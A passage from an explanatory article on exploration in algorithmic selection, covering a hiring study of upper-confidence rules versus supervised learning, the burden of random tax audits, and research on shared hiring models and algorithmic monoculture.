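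The researchers therefore simulated a large change. They gradually raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until the firm would hire every one it interviewed, and held other groups at their actual average. At various dates they used each model to score the same applicants, those from early 2019, so any change in who ranked highest reflected what the model had learned rather than a change in the applicants.

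The upper-confidence rule detected the improvement much sooner than supervised learning did. It selected more Black applicants at first because of their exploration bonuses, and successful interviews then raised its predictions for them. For a while it selected fewer than it would have based on its predictions alone, because it was also exploring other groups. By the end it chose Black applicants almost exclusively. Supervised learning caught up slowly because it had interviewed so few of them. The advantage of exploring was largest when the improving group was one that supervised learning rarely selected.

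When the researchers lowered a minority group's quality instead, the upper-confidence rule sharply reduced that group's interviews once it had detected the decline. Exploration therefore doesn't guarantee any group a lasting share of interviews. These simulations show how fast the rules can respond to a change far larger than most employers would see, but they don't show that the gains from exploration had outweighed the losses at this firm.

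A quota controls those shares directly, but when supervised learning had to match the mix of applicants within each group of 100, its hiring yield fell to about 10 per cent. It had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant in every round, however strong or weak that round's applicants were, whereas the upper-confidence rule could pick several in one round and none in the next. A quota over a longer period would leave more room to choose, so this result doesn't rule out quotas in general.

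Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the upper-confidence rule's data. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24 to 14 per cent, which was still above the recruiters' share, while the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 per cent. The hiring yield fell slightly. Removing a feature that most applicants shared made Asian applicants look more distinctive to the model because of differences in their education and work history.

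### Who bears the cost of exploration

A random audit burdens people the agency has no reason to suspect. The Taxpayer Advocate Service lists professional fees, hours spent collecting documents and stress, and says the programme in effect makes these taxpayers "guinea pigs". The main benefits go to the treasury and to people the agency will leave alone once its model improves. In the 2014 sample, 47 per cent of the random audits led to no change. Henderson and colleagues add that such audits can seem unfair and may make people less willing to comply in future.

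The Taxpayer Advocate Service recommends paying people whose random audits change nothing, except in cases of fraud. The cost would be small relative to the sums at stake. Paying $1,000 for each of the roughly 6,800 no-change audits in the 2014 sample, for example, would cost about $6.8 million. Compensation wouldn't remove all of the burden, since taxpayers still couldn't refuse the audit. But it would make the agency count that burden, which a comparison of yields omits, as a cost of its labels.

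Ending random audits would also harm taxpayers. A model can't detect changes in ordinary returns if its data never include them, and honest taxpayers pay for the evasion it misses. If its predictions get worse, they may also face more needless operational audits. A group that knew it would never be audited might stop complying. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the minimum audit probability in adaptive bin sampling could help deter evasion, because every part of the population has some chance of being audited. However, they didn't include deterrence in their simulation, and they describe the evidence on it as mixed.

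Combining the two kinds of audit reduces the burden but does not remove it. Per 600 audits in the study, random choice produced about 319 no-change results and adaptive bin sampling about 226. Bin sampling therefore spared about 93 people, but its estimate was less precise. To match the precision of a purely random sample, an agency using bin sampling would need more audits, which would bring back some of the burden.

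In hiring, the query is an interview, which is usually an opportunity for the applicant. Exploration may lead some weak applicants to waste days preparing, but fewer interviews would be fruitless than under the firm's existing practice. Li and colleagues estimate that 73 per cent of interviews under the upper-confidence rule would end without a hire, compared with 90 per cent under recruiters. Exploration more clearly harms applicants who lose an interview slot to someone with a lower predicted chance of being hired, because some of those passed over would have got the job.

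However, if an employer never interviews anyone from a group, its strong members cannot prove the model wrong, and the same kind of applicant loses out in every round. Using a small share of interviews for exploration spreads the loss over more people, and the employer can stop exploring if the labels show that the original estimate was right. This makes the fairness case for exploration stronger in hiring than in auditing, where the people who supply the labels gain little from them.

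How a rule explores also determines who supplies the labels. Random choice gives everyone the same chance of selection, while a distinctiveness bonus selects people with unusual records more often. In hiring, the bonus led to more interviews for groups the firm had seldom interviewed. In a tax agency, it would lead to more audits of small groups with unusual returns, however honest they were. An agency that uses such a bonus should therefore compare no-change rates across groups as well as measure total yield.

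### One algorithm for many employers

An employer's decision not to explore matters more if other employers use the same model. A rejected applicant can normally try elsewhere, but a shared model might give them the same low score everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find that part of this worry rests on a mistake.

If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether firms share a ranking or use separate ones. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and the second firm chooses after the first. Under a shared ranking, the second firm hires the first firm's runner-up, so candidate C misses out only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. With separate rankings, C misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations. If every order is equally likely, C's chance of missing out is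 one in three either way.

A shared model can still be worse for a particular group. If it is biased enough to rank every member of the group last, they will all be the first to miss out, whereas separate models might be biased against different groups. Hedden and Raghavan show that other assumptions reverse this comparison, and they conclude that exclusion alone is not a convincing objection to sharing a model.

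Hedden and Raghavan find the loss of exploration more worrying. In one model, people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better average so far. They compare a shared system, where everyone sees all past results, with separate systems, where people see only their own group's results. They prove that over a long enough period, the shared system is more likely to leave society without enough data to identify the better option, because a run of bad luck can make everyone abandon that option at once.

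In the earlier example, with fraud rates of 0.30 and 0.50, greedy selection got stuck with the worse group about 60 per cent of the time. If five offices each began with their own labels and never shared results, the chance that all five would get stuck would be 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, but on average three of them would be inspecting the worse group. The other offices would have the labels needed to correct them, but those three would benefit only if somebody passed the labels on.

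Hiring differs from this model because firms can't all employ the same person. Even with a shared ranking, most firms have to go further down the list and try candidates they would not have chosen first. Hedden and Raghavan tested whether this forced exploration was enough by simulating 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Separate models still had lower regret than a single shared one and left fewer candidates misclassified.

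However, the separate models had an advantage at the start. Each firm began with its own five results per candidate, so ten firms would have 50 between them, while users of the shared model all began with the same five. When the researchers pooled all the firms' starting results in one shared model, its regret was much lower than the separate models', and it classified candidates about equally well. After each round, every firm in the simulation could also see how all the hires had performed, which real employers rarely disclose.

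On this evidence, sharing a model is harmful mainly when it reduces the information that employers collect. Pooling their data could help, but employers would have to agree to it, and combining different tests and records can be expensive. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that users would accept a model with somewhat worse expected results now so that it can learn for later, although they note that LinkedIn, Netflix and Google already experiment to some extent.

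An employer who interviews an unproven applicant pays for the interview, while every other user of a pooled model gets the resulting label free, so each would prefer the others to explore. A supplier could divide the cost by requiring every employer to set aside the same small share of interviews for exploration, or by charging less to employers that interview more applicants from groups with few labels.
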